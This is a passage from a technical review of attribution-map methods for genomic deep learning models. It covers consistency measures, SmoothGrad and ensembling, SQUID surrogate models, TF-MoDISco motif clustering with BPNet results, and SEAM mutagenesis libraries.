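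That leaves the problem of what else to choose it by, since nobody knows the correct map for real data. Majdandzic, Rajesh and colleagues (2022), in *Selecting deep neural networks that yield consistent attribution-based interpretations for genomics*, start from the assumption that real motifs recur in many maps and noise does not. Their simpler measure takes the top tenth of positions in each map, extends each stretch by two letters, and counts the six-letter words found there. It then compares the share *p* of each word with its share *q* in the sequences as a whole:

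Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*).

This sum, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the high-scoring positions contain the same mixture of words as everything else. It grows as a few words make up more of those positions. If there were only four possible words, all equally common overall, and the high scores fell equally often on just two of them, the divergence would be 1 bit.

The second measure uses the scores of all four letters. It corrects the gradients, averages them over three neighbouring positions, and treats each result as a vector. The vectors need only three dimensions because the four corrected scores add up to zero. If the model responds to the same motifs repeatedly, the vectors bunch in a few directions. The measure compares the distribution of directions with a blurred copy of itself, so it is high when the directions are tightly bunched.

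Majdandzic and colleagues tried both measures on 327 networks that all separated the classes of the synthetic data almost perfectly, with an area under the ROC curve of at least 0.97 (a perfect classifier scores 1). The networks differed in their regularisation. The six kinds included training on blends of two sequences, on inputs with added noise, and on inputs altered to mislead the network. For each network, the team calculated a signal-to-noise ratio by dividing the average score inside the planted motifs by the average of the ten highest scores outside them. This ratio varied widely and was unrelated to accuracy, but it tended to rise with both consistency measures. The word count was good for quickly discarding the worst models, and the arrows were better for distinguishing among the rest.

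In a later test of 26 existing models of DNA accessibility, the most accurate models did not have the most consistent maps. Models with higher consistency showed known motifs more clearly, though this was judged by looking at logos because there were no planted motifs to check against.

Consistency measures can also mislead. Majdandzic and colleagues point out that a model that has learned a few motifs well scores higher than one that has learned many. Motifs whose importance depends on their surroundings lower a model's score even if it has learned them correctly. The measures also reward recurring errors. A model that had learned Tn5's cutting preference would highlight the same short sequences in map after map and score well. The measures are therefore useful for choosing among models trained on the same data, but they cannot show that the patterns are correct.

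Others have tried to train models whose maps are clean from the start. *Fourier-Transform-Based Attribution Priors Improve the Interpretability and Stability of Deep Learning Models* (2020) adds a training penalty for attribution scores that fluctuate rapidly along the sequence. In *Identifying regularization schemes that make feature attributions faithful* (2023), Adebayo, Stanton and colleagues go beyond readability and test whether the ranking of inputs by gradient matches how much the output changes when those inputs are altered. They report that it does so only if the model was trained to withstand inputs designed to mislead it. These techniques change the model as well as the map, so they don't help someone who has to explain a model already in use.

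### Irrelevant inputs that the network never discards

Kim, Koo and colleagues (2019) proposed a different explanation for image recognition networks in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, which is that the networks pass irrelevant features forward instead of filtering them out. Most networks contain units called ReLUs, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. The gradient passes back only through units whose input was positive. If a patch of background produces positive numbers in every layer, it will usually get a nonzero gradient whether or not it matters.

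Kim and colleagues tested whether saliency maps can highlight something useless. They replaced the upper left corner of every training image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection, with a 10 by 10 patch of random pixels, then trained a network on these images. The patch contained no information about what was in the picture, and accuracy hardly changed, but the saliency maps were still nonzero on the patch. In a second experiment, they blanked out features inside a network for 100 images. Losing features of the object hurt the prediction much more than losing features of the background. Yet the network seemed to retain both kinds about equally often, though they judged this by eye and did not measure it.

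Their remedy, Rectified Gradient, changes the backward pass. At each layer, it multiplies each unit's activity by the gradient arriving at it and blocks the gradient unless the product exceeds a threshold. In their main comparisons, only the top 2% of units in each layer passed the threshold, and the resulting maps had almost no background noise.

It is less clear that the maps had become more faithful. Kim and colleagues concluded that saliency maps can be untruthful, but their first experiment supports a weaker claim. A network that has never learned to ignore the patch may give slightly different outputs when the patch changes, and a nonzero gradient correctly reflects that. The map would be accurate about the model even though the patch is irrelevant to recognising the picture, and blocking small gradients would hide a real, if undesirable, dependence. Kim and colleagues list this possibility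 among the rival hypotheses, alongside saturation and abrupt changes in the gradient, and they add that not all the noise need come from irrelevant features. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still calls it uncertain whether such noise encodes real features of the model or comes from the limitations of the method.

Similar experiments are easy to set up for DNA, where researchers can add inputs they know are useless and see what scores those inputs get. The largest recent test of SmoothGrad in genomics did this.

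### SmoothGrad on half a million variants

SmoothGrad is meant to reduce noise from ripples in the function by averaging the maps of noisy copies of the input. Adding more noise gives a steadier map, but one that describes a wider neighbourhood and less of the input itself. For images, common settings are about 50 copies and noise of 5 to 20% of the range of pixel values. With one-hot DNA, the noise pushes every copy off the simplex, so the gradients also need to be corrected by subtracting the means, which gives the same result before or after averaging.

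In *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics*, Reynolds and Pan (2025) trained networks to predict height from more than half a million genetic variants, using data on about 300,000 UK Biobank participants. Each input entry records how many copies of a variant a person carries, so the inputs are not sequences. Reynolds and Pan compared four attribution methods with and without SmoothGrad, and averaged the absolute scores over about 33,000 people to get one score per variant.

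To measure recall, they added 400 artificial variants built to be associated with height and counted how many landed in the top 1% of scores. To measure precision, they gave the network a decoy for every real variant, made by shuffling the variant's values among people to remove any link with height. If the top 1% contained 1,000 real variants and 150 decoys, they would assume that about 150 of the real ones were useless too, giving a precision of 0.85. To measure stability, they trained ten networks and divided the standard deviation of each variant's score by its mean. The table lists the median of these ratios as "disagreement".

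| Method | SmoothGrad | Recall | Precision | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | no | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.38 |
| Saliency | yes | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.41 |
| Integrated gradients | no | 0.40 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Integrated gradients | yes | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.43 |

DeepLIFT and Gradient SHAP, a version of expected gradients, gave nearly the same figures as integrated gradients. Averaged over the four methods, SmoothGrad raised recall by about 0.16 and precision by about 0.06, but the whole gain came from the three that use a baseline. Plain saliency had the best overall score, and SmoothGrad made it slightly less stable.

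The baseline may explain this pattern. Reynolds and Pan used the most common genotype as the baseline, and all three methods multiply by the difference from the baseline, so a person with the most common genotype scores zero for that variant regardless of how the network uses it. Adding noise moves everyone off the baseline. The biggest gain was for variants whose effect is equally strong with one copy or two. For these, the recall of integrated gradients rose from 0.39 to 0.99, while saliency already had a recall of 0.99 without SmoothGrad. If the baseline is the reason, SmoothGrad mostly corrected a problem the baseline caused, and the result is little evidence of whether SmoothGrad would improve a saliency map of DNA.

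SmoothGrad did little to reduce differences between models. With or without it, the typical score varied by around 40% of its mean from one training run to the next. The method smooths each network separately, so the smoothed networks can still differ.

### Averaging over retrained models

To deal with that disagreement, researchers train several networks on the same data from different starting weights, compute a map with each, and average the maps. For gradients, this gives the same result as averaging the networks' outputs and then computing one map, because the derivative of an average is the average of the derivatives. The same holds for ISM.

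It does make a difference for scores based on prediction error. One such score, leave-one-covariate-out, is the increase in a model's error after retraining without a given input. Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, show that one should then average the models first. If *B* models have outputs with correlation ρ, the error in the importance score is smaller than with averaged scores by a factor of

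ρ + (1 − ρ)/*B*,

apart from the error due to limited test data. With a correlation of 0.3 and ten models, the factor is 0.37. Their main theory leaves out gradient-based maps, but the same expression gives the variance that remains after averaging *B* maps whose errors have correlation ρ. Ten maps reduce it to 37% of the original and fifty to 31%, but no number of maps will bring it below 30%.

Averaging keeps whatever the models have in common. Ten networks trained on the same accessibility data will all learn Tn5's preference, and averaging their maps makes that preference look more certain. This matters when an average serves as the standard of comparison. Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo used the average saliency map of 50 networks with slightly different designs to judge their correction on real binding data, where the true map is unknown. This is a sensible way to measure random error, but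 it treats whatever the 50 networks share as correct.

### Fitting a simpler model to the predictions

SQUID avoids gradients altogether. Seitz, McCandlish and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting cis-regulatory mechanisms from genomic deep neural networks using surrogate models*, take one sequence and generate 100,000 variants of it, mutating each letter with a probability of 10%. They run the network on all of them and fit a simpler model, called a surrogate, to its predictions. In its basic form the surrogate adds up one number for each letter at each position,

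φ = Σ θ(position, letter),

and passes the sum through a curve, *y* = *g*(φ), which can level off at the top and bottom. It also estimates how widely the network's predictions scatter around the curve. The fitted numbers θ form the attribution map.

Each mutation occurs in about 3,300 of the variants, always with a different set of other mutations, so ripples in the network's function largely average out. The method also handles saturation better than ISM, which gives both motifs a score of zero in the either-motif example. Suppose each motif has eight letters and any mutation in a motif destroys it. A motif then survives in 43% of the variants. Variants that keep the first motif all have an output of 1, while those that have lost it average 0.43, because only 43% of them still have the second motif. The fit detects this difference of 0.57, and it detects the same difference for the second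 motif.

The curve lets the surrogate model mutation effects that level off. For the protein AP-1, which binds TGAGTCA, almost any two mutations in the site brought the network's prediction down to the background level, and further mutations could not lower it much more. In one example, a purely additive surrogate explained 58% of the variance in the network's predictions, compared with 86% for a surrogate with a curve.

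To test the maps, Seitz and colleagues collected 50 genomic sequences containing the same binding site and measured how far each map lay from the average of the 50. SQUID's maps varied less than those of ISM, saliency, DeepLIFT or DeepSHAP in nearly every comparison, across three networks and a range of proteins. SQUID's maps also changed less during benign overfitting than those of saliency, SmoothGrad and DeepSHAP in the experiment with GABPA. Both tests favour smooth maps, though, and a method could do well in them by erasing real differences between sequences.

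Their third test avoids this weakness by comparing the scores with laboratory measurements. For 15 stretches of human DNA linked to disease, other researchers had measured how single-letter changes affect activity. With the network Enformer, the average correlation between scores and measurements was 0.30 for saliency, 0.45 for ISM and 0.48 for SQUID, and the order was the same with two other networks. ISM gives exactly what the network predicts for a single change, so SQUID achieved its small gain over ISM by departing from the network's predictions. That departure is an improvement for somebody who wants to know what a variant does in a cell, but an error for somebody checking how the network behaves on that variant.

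SQUID needs 100,000 predictions and a fit for every map. Its developers recommend it for close study of particular sequences, and in 2026 Nagai and colleagues still described the computation it requires as limiting it to that use. Researchers need a faster method to cluster thousands of maps from across the genome.

### Retrain, recompute, correlate

Anyone with access to the training data can measure how noisy a set of maps is before clustering it:

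1. Train the same network five to ten times with different random starting weights, and drop any run that is clearly less accurate on test data.
2. Compute maps of the same few hundred test sequences with every network. Keep the output, method and baseline the same, and apply the gradient correction if the method uses gradients.
3. For each sequence, correlate the maps from every pair of networks across all positions and letters, and average the correlations.

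If each score is the sum of a part common to all the networks and an independent random part, the average correlation *r* is the common part's share of the variance. It also indicates how many networks are worth training. The averages of two separate groups of *B* networks should have a correlation of

*Br* / (1 + (*B* − 1)*r*).

With *r* = 0.5, the averages of two groups of ten would correlate at 0.91. Correlation suits signed maps better than the ratio Reynolds and Pan used, because signed scores can average close to zero and make the ratio very large.

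Maps also vary with the random draws used for shuffled baselines and noisy copies. Correlating two sets of maps from the same network, each computed with new draws, measures this variation. If the correlation is 0.95 but maps from different networks correlate at only 0.5, more shuffles will hardly help, and the effort should go into retraining or choosing a smoother model.

A high correlation between maps of the same sequence does not guarantee that the maps are informative. A method that returned the same map for every sequence would score 1, and heavy smoothing also makes maps of different sequences more alike. Correlating maps of different sequences is therefore a useful check. If a remedy raises these correlations as much as it raises those between maps of the same sequence, it has made the maps more alike without making them more informative.

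## Clustering short high-scoring segments into motifs

Sequences from different parts of a genome may share a motif but little else. A GATA site can be at position 30 of one sequence and position 170 of another, on either strand. The motif discovery method TF-MoDISco therefore cuts out the high-scoring stretches, called seqlets, slides them along one another to find the best alignment, and clusters the ones that match. The default settings below are those of version 0.5.6.5, which Shrikumar and colleagues describe in their technical note.

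### Cutting out seqlets

The program slides a window along each map one letter at a time and adds up the scores inside it. In the invented ten-letter map, the four highest single scores included only two letters of GATA. With a window of four letters, the highest sum is 2.2, at positions 4 to 7, where GATA is. The next highest is 1.8, one position to the left. Adding neighbouring scores partly cancels their random errors but makes the edges of the motif less certain. In practice the windows are about 20 letters wide.

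The program sets the threshold for a window's sum using a null distribution, which is the distribution of sums expected where there is no motif. The user can supply one by computing maps of dinucleotide-shuffled sequences. Otherwise the program treats the small sums as mostly noise and fits them with a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and exponentially falling tails. It fits positive and negative sums separately in case the noise is asymmetric. It then compares the real sums with the null to estimate what proportion of windows at a given height are noise, and sets the threshold where this proportion falls to the user's chosen false discovery rate.

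The program overrides that choice if fewer than 3% or more than 20% of all windows pass, moving the threshold until the share is within those limits. So at least 3% of windows pass even if the maps contain only noise, and a user who asks for a strict false discovery rate may not get it. Later steps have to remove the extra windows.

The program takes the window with the largest absolute sum among those that pass, adds a few letters on each side, and makes the result a seqlet. It discards the windows that overlap the seqlet by more than half, then repeats until no windows are left. It puts seqlets that raise the output and seqlets that lower it into separate groups, called metaclusters, and the remaining steps process each group separately.

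### A quick comparison and a careful one

Fifty thousand seqlets form about 1.25 billion pairs, and comparing one pair carefully requires trying many alignments. The program therefore starts with a quick comparison based on gapped *k*-mers, which are short patterns with some letters fixed and others free. For example, G·TA means G, any letter, T, A. In the invented map this pattern occurs at positions 4 to 7, and its score is the sum over the fixed letters, 0.8 + 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.9. Each seqlet becomes a list of such scores, one for every gapped *k*-mer, and the program measures the similarity of two lists by the cosine of the angle between them. The lists don't record where in the seqlet a pattern occurred, so the program can compare them without aligning the seqlets.

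For each seqlet, the program keeps the 500 most similar others and compares only those carefully. That reduces 1.25 billion pairs to at most 25 million. The careful comparison uses a measure called continuous Jaccard similarity. The ordinary Jaccard similarity of two sets is the size of their intersection divided by the size of their union. For two scores *x* and *y*, Shrikumar and colleagues define the intersection as the smaller of |*x*| and |*y*|, with a minus sign if *x* and *y* have opposite signs, and the union as the larger of the two. The similarity of two seqlets is

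Σ intersection / Σ union,

summed over all positions. It is 1 for identical seqlets and −1 if every score has the opposite sign.

The technical note explains the choice with three short lists of scores:

*a* = (−1, −1, −2, 4, −1, −1, −1)

*b* = (0, 0, 0, 4, 0, 0, 0)

*c* = (−1, −1, −2, 0, −1, −1, −1)

List *b* agrees with *a* at one position, and *c* agrees with *a* at six. For *a* and *b*, the intersections add up to 4 and the unions to 1 + 1 + 2 + 4 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 11. For *a* and *c*, the intersections add up to 7 and the unions again to 11.

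| Pair | Positions that agree | Correlation | Continuous Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* and *b* | 1 of 7 | 0.98 | 4/11 ≈ 0.36 |
| *a* and *c* | 6 of 7 | 0.87 | 7/11 ≈ 0.64 |

Correlation ranks *b* as the better match because it multiplies the scores at each position, so the product is 16 where two lists agree on a 4 but only 1 where they agree on a 1. It also subtracts each list's mean, which one extreme score can shift. Jaccard similarity gives a 4 only four times the weight of a 1, so it suits maps in which single letters sometimes get scores that are far too high or too low. With correlation, two unrelated seqlets with a spike at the same position would look almost identical, and a copy of a motif that had lost its tallest letter would match the other copies less well.

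The Jaccard ordering is not right for every kind of noise. If the errors were small and spread over all positions, the six low scores in *a* might be the noise, and *b* would represent the same site more accurately. Shrikumar and colleagues return to correlation later in the procedure, when they compare averages of many seqlets. They found that it works better there because averages are less noisy.

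In practice, the program first scales each seqlet so that its absolute scores add up to 1, so a weak copy of a motif can match a strong one. In the example, scaling changes the similarities to 4/18 and 7/15 but keeps their order. The program compares the hypothetical scores for absent letters as well as the actual scores, so two sites with different letters at one position can still match. It tries every alignment in which the seqlets overlap by at least 70% of their length. It also tries the reverse complement, which is the same stretch read from the other strand of the DNA, and keeps the highest similarity.

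Each seqlet now has two sets of similarities to its neighbours, one from a quick measure and one from a more careful measure. The program discards the seqlet if the rank correlation between the two sets is below 0.15. Shrikumar and colleagues justify this by their observation that such seqlets tended to look like noise. A likely reason is that copies of a motif share short patterns and also align well, whereas noisy seqlets resemble one another only by chance, and those chance resemblances differ from one measure to the other.

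### From similarities to clusters

A single cut-off for "similar" would not work for every motif. A weak motif may have many near matches in the data and a strong one fewer, so a similarity that is high for one may be ordinary for the other. The program therefore adjusts the scale for each seqlet, using a step from t-SNE, a method for drawing complicated data in two dimensions. It first converts each positive similarity *s* into a distance,

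*d* = log(2/*s* − 1),

which is 0 when *s* = 1 and grows without limit as *s* approaches 0. It then gives the neighbours of seqlet *i* weights proportional to

exp(−β*ᵢd*) = (*s* / (2 − *s*))^β*ᵢ*.

A neighbour with a similarity of 0.5 gets one third of the weight of a perfect match if β is 1, but only 1/81 if β is 4. The program sets β separately for each seqlet so that the weight is spread over roughly ten neighbours. This makes β high in crowded regions, where only very close matches count, and low where seqlets are sparse, so that looser matches count too. Shrikumar and colleagues chose ten because it worked well for finding small clusters.

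The weighted links between seqlets form a network, and the program searches it for communities, which are groups with strong links inside them and weak links between them. The usual measure is modularity, which compares the total weight of the links inside the groups with the total expected by chance. The Louvain algorithm starts with every seqlet in its own group and moves seqlets between groups as long as this raises the modularity. It then treats each group as a single node and repeats the process. The user does not have to set the number of motifs in advance.

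Louvain's result depends on random choices, and Shrikumar and colleagues found it somewhat unstable. They therefore ran the algorithm 200 times, recorded how often each pair of seqlets was grouped together, and clustered the seqlets again using those frequencies as the similarities. Louvain can also produce groups whose members are poorly connected with one another. The Leiden algorithm, which newer versions of TF-MoDISco offer, was designed to prevent this. Averaging over runs did not work well with Leiden, so the program runs it with 50 random seeds and keeps the grouping with the highest modularity.

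### Averaging, splitting and merging

To build a motif from a cluster, the program starts with the seqlet that has the highest total score and adds the others in descending order of score. It places each one where it best matches the average so far, then updates the average. The aligned seqlets give a table of letter frequencies and a table of average scores, called a contribution weight matrix, which JASPAR now stores for some of its motifs.

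The program then trims the edges, where few seqlets contribute, and extends the remaining seqlets to fill the new boundaries. The extended seqlets often include informative letters that the first cut missed, so the program clusters all of them a second time. Shrikumar and colleagues found that the second round made the results better and more stable.

Two further checks correct the clusters. To find wrongly merged motifs, the program tries to split each cluster in two. If the averages of the two halves have a correlation below 0.8, it accepts the split and checks each half the same way. To find duplicates, it compares the averages of different clusters and merges clusters if the correlation is at least 0.84 and they are also similar enough by a second measure, which accounts for how tightly packed the clusters are. Because motif A may resemble B, and B resemble C, without A resembling C,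 the program first checks that no two motifs in the combined group are incompatible.

Finally, the program disbands clusters with fewer than 30 seqlets. It moves each of their seqlets to the most similar remaining motif if the Jaccard similarity is above 0.2.

Shrikumar and colleagues set the cut-offs for merging by looking at results. The number of motifs is therefore partly a convention, and finding 20 motifs in one analysis and 30 in another does not necessarily mean that the second model has learned more.

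### What the method found with BPNet

In *Base-resolution models of transcription factor binding reveal soft motif syntax*, Avsec, Weilert and colleagues (2021) used TF-MoDISco to find out what BPNet had learned about four proteins in mouse stem cells: Oct4, Sox2, Nanog and Klf4. They had trained BPNet on ChIP-nexus data, which locate a protein's binding sites to within about one letter. The maps covered 147,974 regions of 1,000 letters each. TF-MoDISco found 51 motifs, but the team did not accept all of them without question.

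Eighteen of the motifs were more than 40 letters long, and most of these overlapped with known repeats, chiefly retrotransposons, which are stretches of DNA that have copied themselves around the genome. The copies match along their whole length because they descend from a common ancestor, so the match does not imply that a protein recognises the whole sequence. The letter frequencies showed the entire repeat, but the averaged scores highlighted only the short binding sites within it.

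The other 33 motifs looked like binding sites, but many were slight variants of one another. Avsec and colleagues grouped them by similarity and picked 11 representatives by hand. These included the well-known motifs of Sox2 and Klf4, and a double Oct4 site that nobody had shown to be bound in these cells. Two others belonged to Zic3 and Esrrb, which were not in the training data. The team then ran ChIP-nexus on both proteins. Zic3 left a strong footprint at its predicted sites, and Esrrb left a more diffuse one. This is better evidence than a match in a motif database, because the new experiments could have found no binding at the predicted sites.

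Earlier studies had disagreed about Nanog's motif. TF-MoDISco found three versions, all with the main footprint around the letters TCA. In the averaged scores of the main version, A and T also stood out on both sides of the motif about every 10.5 letters, which is one turn of the DNA helix. The letter frequencies did not show this pattern. Pairs of Nanog sites in the genome also tended to be a multiple of about 10.5 letters apart.

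Avsec and colleagues compared BPNet's binding predictions with and without particular motifs. In these predictions, a Sox2 site helps Nanog bind nearby, but a Nanog site does not help Sox2 bind. They tested this by using CRISPR to edit the DNA of living cells in a region where the two sites are about 120 letters apart. In some cells they changed two letters of the Sox2 site, and in others two letters of the Nanog site, using three separately grown cell lines for each mutation.

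| Mutated site | Sox2 binding | Nanog binding |
|---|---|---|
| Sox2 | lost at the site | almost gone near the Sox2 site, reduced at the Nanog site |
| Nanog | not noticeably changed | lost at the site, reduced nearby |

All four results matched BPNet's predictions. They show that the letters in the disputed Nanog motif matter in living cells, at least in this region. But Avsec and colleagues chose a region with both motifs and periodic Nanog binding, so the experiment provides little evidence about how many of the 51 patterns would pass a similar test.

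### The faster version and two studies from 2026

Most researchers who run the method today use tfmodisco-lite, a shorter and faster rewrite whose first two main versions came out in September 2022 (piwheels, *modisco-lite*). In a comparison on one ATAC-seq experiment with up to 100,000 seqlets, the original program took 5 hours and used 35 gigabytes of memory, while version 2.0.0 took a little over an hour and a half and used 8 gigabytes (PyPI, *tfmodisco-lite*). The rewrite follows the same general procedure, with Leiden for the clustering, but its results can differ slightly because of small corrections and different sorting.

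Biayna, Baranovskii and colleagues (2026), in *The periphery of nuclear speckles defines a spatially and temporally regulated compartment*, used tfmodisco-lite to study introns, the parts of an RNA that cells normally cut out. They trained one model to recognise introns that stay in, called retained introns, and another to tell long-lived retained introns from short-lived ones. They then clustered the attributions for the two ends of each intron. The signals that normally guide the cutting were depleted in retained introns, as earlier work had found. Other motifs matched the binding sites of proteins such as SRSF1 and HNRNPF. The first model separated its classes well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.86, but the second reached only 0.71, so its motifs come from a much less accurate model.

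Spiro, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *A scalable approach to investigating sequence-to-function predictions from personal genomes*, replaced most of the steps. They had trained two models of DNA methylation, a chemical mark on DNA, one on the standard human genome and the other on the genomes of 513 people. To find which motifs each model relied on more, they pooled the seqlets from both models before clustering, then tested whether each cluster contained more seqlets from one model than expected. Pooling avoids having to match two separate lists of motifs afterwards.

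Their seqlets came from the recursive caller in tangermeme, a software package for analysing trained models. *Tangermeme* (Schreiber, 2026) defines a seqlet as a stretch whose total score is significantly higher than expected by chance, and in which every shorter stretch of at least four letters is also significant. Seqlet length can therefore vary with the motif. The program calculates the totals expected by chance by adding up scores drawn at random from all the maps, which treats neighbouring scores as independent.

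Schreiber compared this caller with TF-MoDISco's on 100 random sequences, each with the motif of the protein MYC placed in the middle. TF-MoDISco's seqlets were longer and covered much more of each sequence. But when Schreiber varied the recursive caller's threshold, its precision and recall followed a curve that passed close to TF-MoDISco's result, so neither caller was clearly more accurate. Cutting out too much does little harm in TF-MoDISco because later steps split or discard the surplus, but the choice of threshold matters more without those steps.

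Spiro and colleagues clustered the seqlets with an agglomerative method, which starts with each seqlet in its own cluster and repeatedly joins the two closest clusters. They used complete linkage, which defines the distance between two clusters as the distance between their two least similar members. They stopped joining clusters at a distance of 0.05, so every pair of seqlets within a cluster is closer than that. This prevents a chain of gradually changing seqlets from forming one cluster, as can happen with Leiden, but it can also divide a variable motif into several clusters.

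| Step | Avsec and colleagues | Biayna and colleagues | Spiro and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting out seqlets | 21-letter windows, false discovery rate 0.01 | tfmodisco-lite, false discovery rate 0.05 | recursive caller, *P* below 0.005, 2 extra flanking letters |
| Similarity | continuous Jaccard | continuous Jaccard | *P*-value of a correlation |
| Clustering | Louvain | Leiden | agglomerative, complete linkage |
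| Choosing what to report | 11 of 33 short motifs, by hand | at least 20 seqlets | a significant match to a known motif |

The last row affects what each study could discover. Spiro and colleagues showed only clusters that matched a motif database, which removes many false patterns but also any real, uncatalogued motif. Biayna and colleagues likewise named only proteins whose known motifs matched.

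### Which settings matter, and how failures look

Three settings largely determine which motifs can appear: how much of each map the program searches, how strict the threshold for seqlets is, and how many seqlets it clusters. By default, tfmodisco-lite searches only the middle 400 positions of each input, so it ignores four fifths of a 2,000-letter input unless the user sets a wider window. *CREsted* (2026), which introduces a package for modelling enhancers, used a window of 1,000 positions in its analysis of mouse brain cells.

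Schreiber considers the *P*-value threshold probably the most important setting for the recursive caller. The false discovery rate has a similar role in TF-MoDISco, within limits of 3% and 20%. A strict threshold loses weak binding sites, and a lenient one adds noise that may form its own clusters.

The number of seqlets varies widely between studies. Avsec and colleagues clustered up to 50,000 per protein, the most their computer could handle with 250 gigabytes of memory. CREsted's documentation gives a default of 5,000 per metacluster. *Multiomics and deep learning dissect regulatory syntax in human development* (2026) allowed a million positive and a million negative seqlets per cell type. Biayna and colleagues report setting n_seqs to 1,000. If this setting is the package's limit on seqlets, their value is half the 2,000 listed as low in the package description.

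A low limit on the number of seqlets can cause the program to miss rare motifs. Suppose 100,000 seqlets pass the threshold, 300 of them contain a particular motif, and the program clusters a random 5,000. About 15 of those will contain the motif, fewer than the minimum of 20 in CREsted's default settings or 30 in the technical note. The program then disbands the cluster, and some of its seqlets may join a more common motif and slightly distort that motif's average. The list of motifs doesn't show that this has happened. Running the program again with more seqlets is a simple check, because motifs that appear only in the larger run were probably near the cut-off.

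The opposite problem, one motif split into several, is easier to see because the list contains near-duplicates that differ by a letter or two or a shift of a few positions. In *A mechanistically interpretable neural network for regulatory genomics*, Tseng, Eraslan and colleagues (2024) compared TF-MoDISco with other ways of extracting motifs from networks, on both simulated and real data. TF-MoDISco recovered many of the relevant motifs, but also returned many duplicates and many patterns that matched no relevant motif. They attribute these duplicates and unmatched patterns to noisy scores and fragile clustering.

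Tseng and colleagues were presenting a competing method, a network designed to learn one motif in each first-layer filter, and their scoring favours a short list of known motifs. On real data, this scoring would count a new motif as an error, and might do the same to a genuine variant, such as the second and third forms of the Nanog motif. The simulated data do not have this problem, because the correct motifs are known. Avsec and colleagues reduced 33 motifs to 11, which also suggests that near-duplicates are common. Merging them more aggressively would shorten the list but could average two real variants into a motif that fits neither.

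Flanks cause a different kind of error. The letters beside a strong motif sometimes get noisy scores of the opposite sign, and a window centred on them can pass the threshold for negative seqlets. When the program extends these seqlets, they include the neighbouring motif, which makes the average score of a negative cluster positive. Shrikumar and colleagues observed this and made the program discard such motifs, but the check does not detect flanks whose scores have the same sign as the motif. A pattern that always occurs at the same distance from a well-known motif is therefore suspect, although two proteins that bind side by side can produce the same result.

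Some results are so poor that the whole run has to be discarded. In the study of human development, the researchers inspected the motifs for each cell type and dropped ten cell types because their models had mostly learned simple repetitive patterns. More clustering would not have helped, since the patterns came from the models. It also can't correct an attribution method's consistent errors.

RNA motifs need an extra check because RNA has only one strand. The program still tries the reverse complement of every seqlet, so it can report a motif that the RNA does not contain. *Decoding exon inclusion in the human brain reveals more divergent splicing mechanisms* (2026) therefore checked the orientation of the seqlets behind each motif and kept an orientation only if at least 25 sequences supported it.

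Even a perfect list of motifs does not show how they are arranged. The results file records where each clustered seqlet came from, but it does not cover other seqlets, and the clustering does not use the locations. To study spacing, Avsec and colleagues had to scan all their maps again for high-scoring stretches that matched one of the 11 motifs, which gave them 241,005 sites. Fi-NeMo, a newer program documented by the Kundaje Lab, finds such sites by rebuilding each map from as few copies of the averaged motifs as possible. Tangermeme can count pairs of motifs and the distances between them.

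*A deep learning model captures position-specific effects of plant regulatory sequences* (2026) recovered some of the positions by running tfmodisco-lite separately on each 100-letter stretch around the start and end of genes. All these approaches find the motifs first and their arrangement afterwards, so they miss any part of the arrangement that involves a motif lost in clustering. Clustering whole maps keeps the arrangement but requires sequences that line up position by position.

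## Clustering whole maps of variants of one sequence

SEAM (Systematic Explanation of Attribution-based Mechanisms) clusters whole attribution maps. It mutates one reference sequence many times, so the resulting sequences line up. It then computes a map for every variant, clusters the maps, and summarises the maps and sequences in each cluster. Each run therefore describes only one stretch of DNA and its close variants. Seitz, McCandlish and colleagues introduced the method at a workshop in April 2025, in *Decoding the Mechanistic Impact of Genetic Variation on Regulatory Sequences*. Seitz and colleagues gave the full account in their October 2025 preprint on fly enhancers and human promoters. No journal version had appeared by early December 2026.

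### The mutagenesis library

A mutagenesis library is a set of variants of one reference sequence, made by random mutation at a chosen rate. SEAM's usual library has 100,000 variants, and each letter has a 10% chance of changing to one of the other three. The number of changes in a variant follows a Poisson distribution with mean *Lr*, where *L* is the length of the sequence and *r* is the mutation rate. For a 249-letter fly enhancer, the mean is 24.9 and the standard deviation is about 5, so nearly all variants have between 10 and 40 changes.

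The mutation rate determines which combinations of intact and broken binding sites the library contains. The table assumes that each site is eight letters long and that any mutation within a site destroys it.

| In a library of 100,000 variants | 1% mutation | 10% mutation | 40% mutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variants that keep a given site | 92% | 43% | 1.7% |
| Variants that lose both of two given sites | 0.6% | 32% | 97% |
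| Variants with one particular pair of letter changes | about 1 | about 110 | about 1,800 |

At a mutation rate of 1%, most variants still have all their sites, and at 40% hardly any sites remain intact. A rate of 10% gives thousands of examples of every combination of two sites.

The variants are also very different from the DNA the network learned from. A typical variant differs from the reference at about one letter in ten, while two people's genomes differ at roughly one in a thousand. In *Toward generalizable and interpretable AI in regulatory genomics*, the journal version of their review, Nagai, Murphy and colleagues (2026) describe such models as inconsistent across genetic variation even when they predict well on unseen parts of the genome. A cluster of maps may therefore accurately describe how a network responds to the variants even if a cell would respond differently.

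### Why the maps are comparable

SEAM substitutes letters but never inserts or deletes them, so position 121 in one variant corresponds to position 121 in every other. That makes it possible to compare two maps by subtracting one from the other. A map of 249 letters has 996 scores, and SEAM measures the Euclidean distance between two maps,

*d* = √ Σ (score in map 1 − score in map 2)²,

where the sum runs over all positions and letters.

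Suppose each letter of a GATA site scores 1 and everything else scores 0. Two maps with GATA in the same place have a distance of 0. A map with GATA and a map without it differ in four scores, so their distance is √4 = 2. If both maps have GATA but at non-overlapping positions, they differ in eight scores, and their distance is √8, or about 2.8. Two unaligned sequences with the same motif would thus be farther apart in whole-map distance than a sequence with the motif and one without it.

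Alignment does not remove every irrelevant difference. If the attribution method multiplies by the one-hot input, a change from A to C that does not affect the model's behaviour still moves a score from one column to another and increases the distance between maps. By default, the version of integrated gradients documented in SEAM's *API Reference* leaves out this multiplication and keeps scores for all four letters.

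Squaring the differences gives strong motifs most of the influence. One difference of 1 counts as much as a hundred differences of 0.1, so a weak site may never get its own cluster. Users can crop the maps to a region around the weak site before clustering, which stops strong motifs elsewhere from dominating the distances.

### Ward's method and its memory cost

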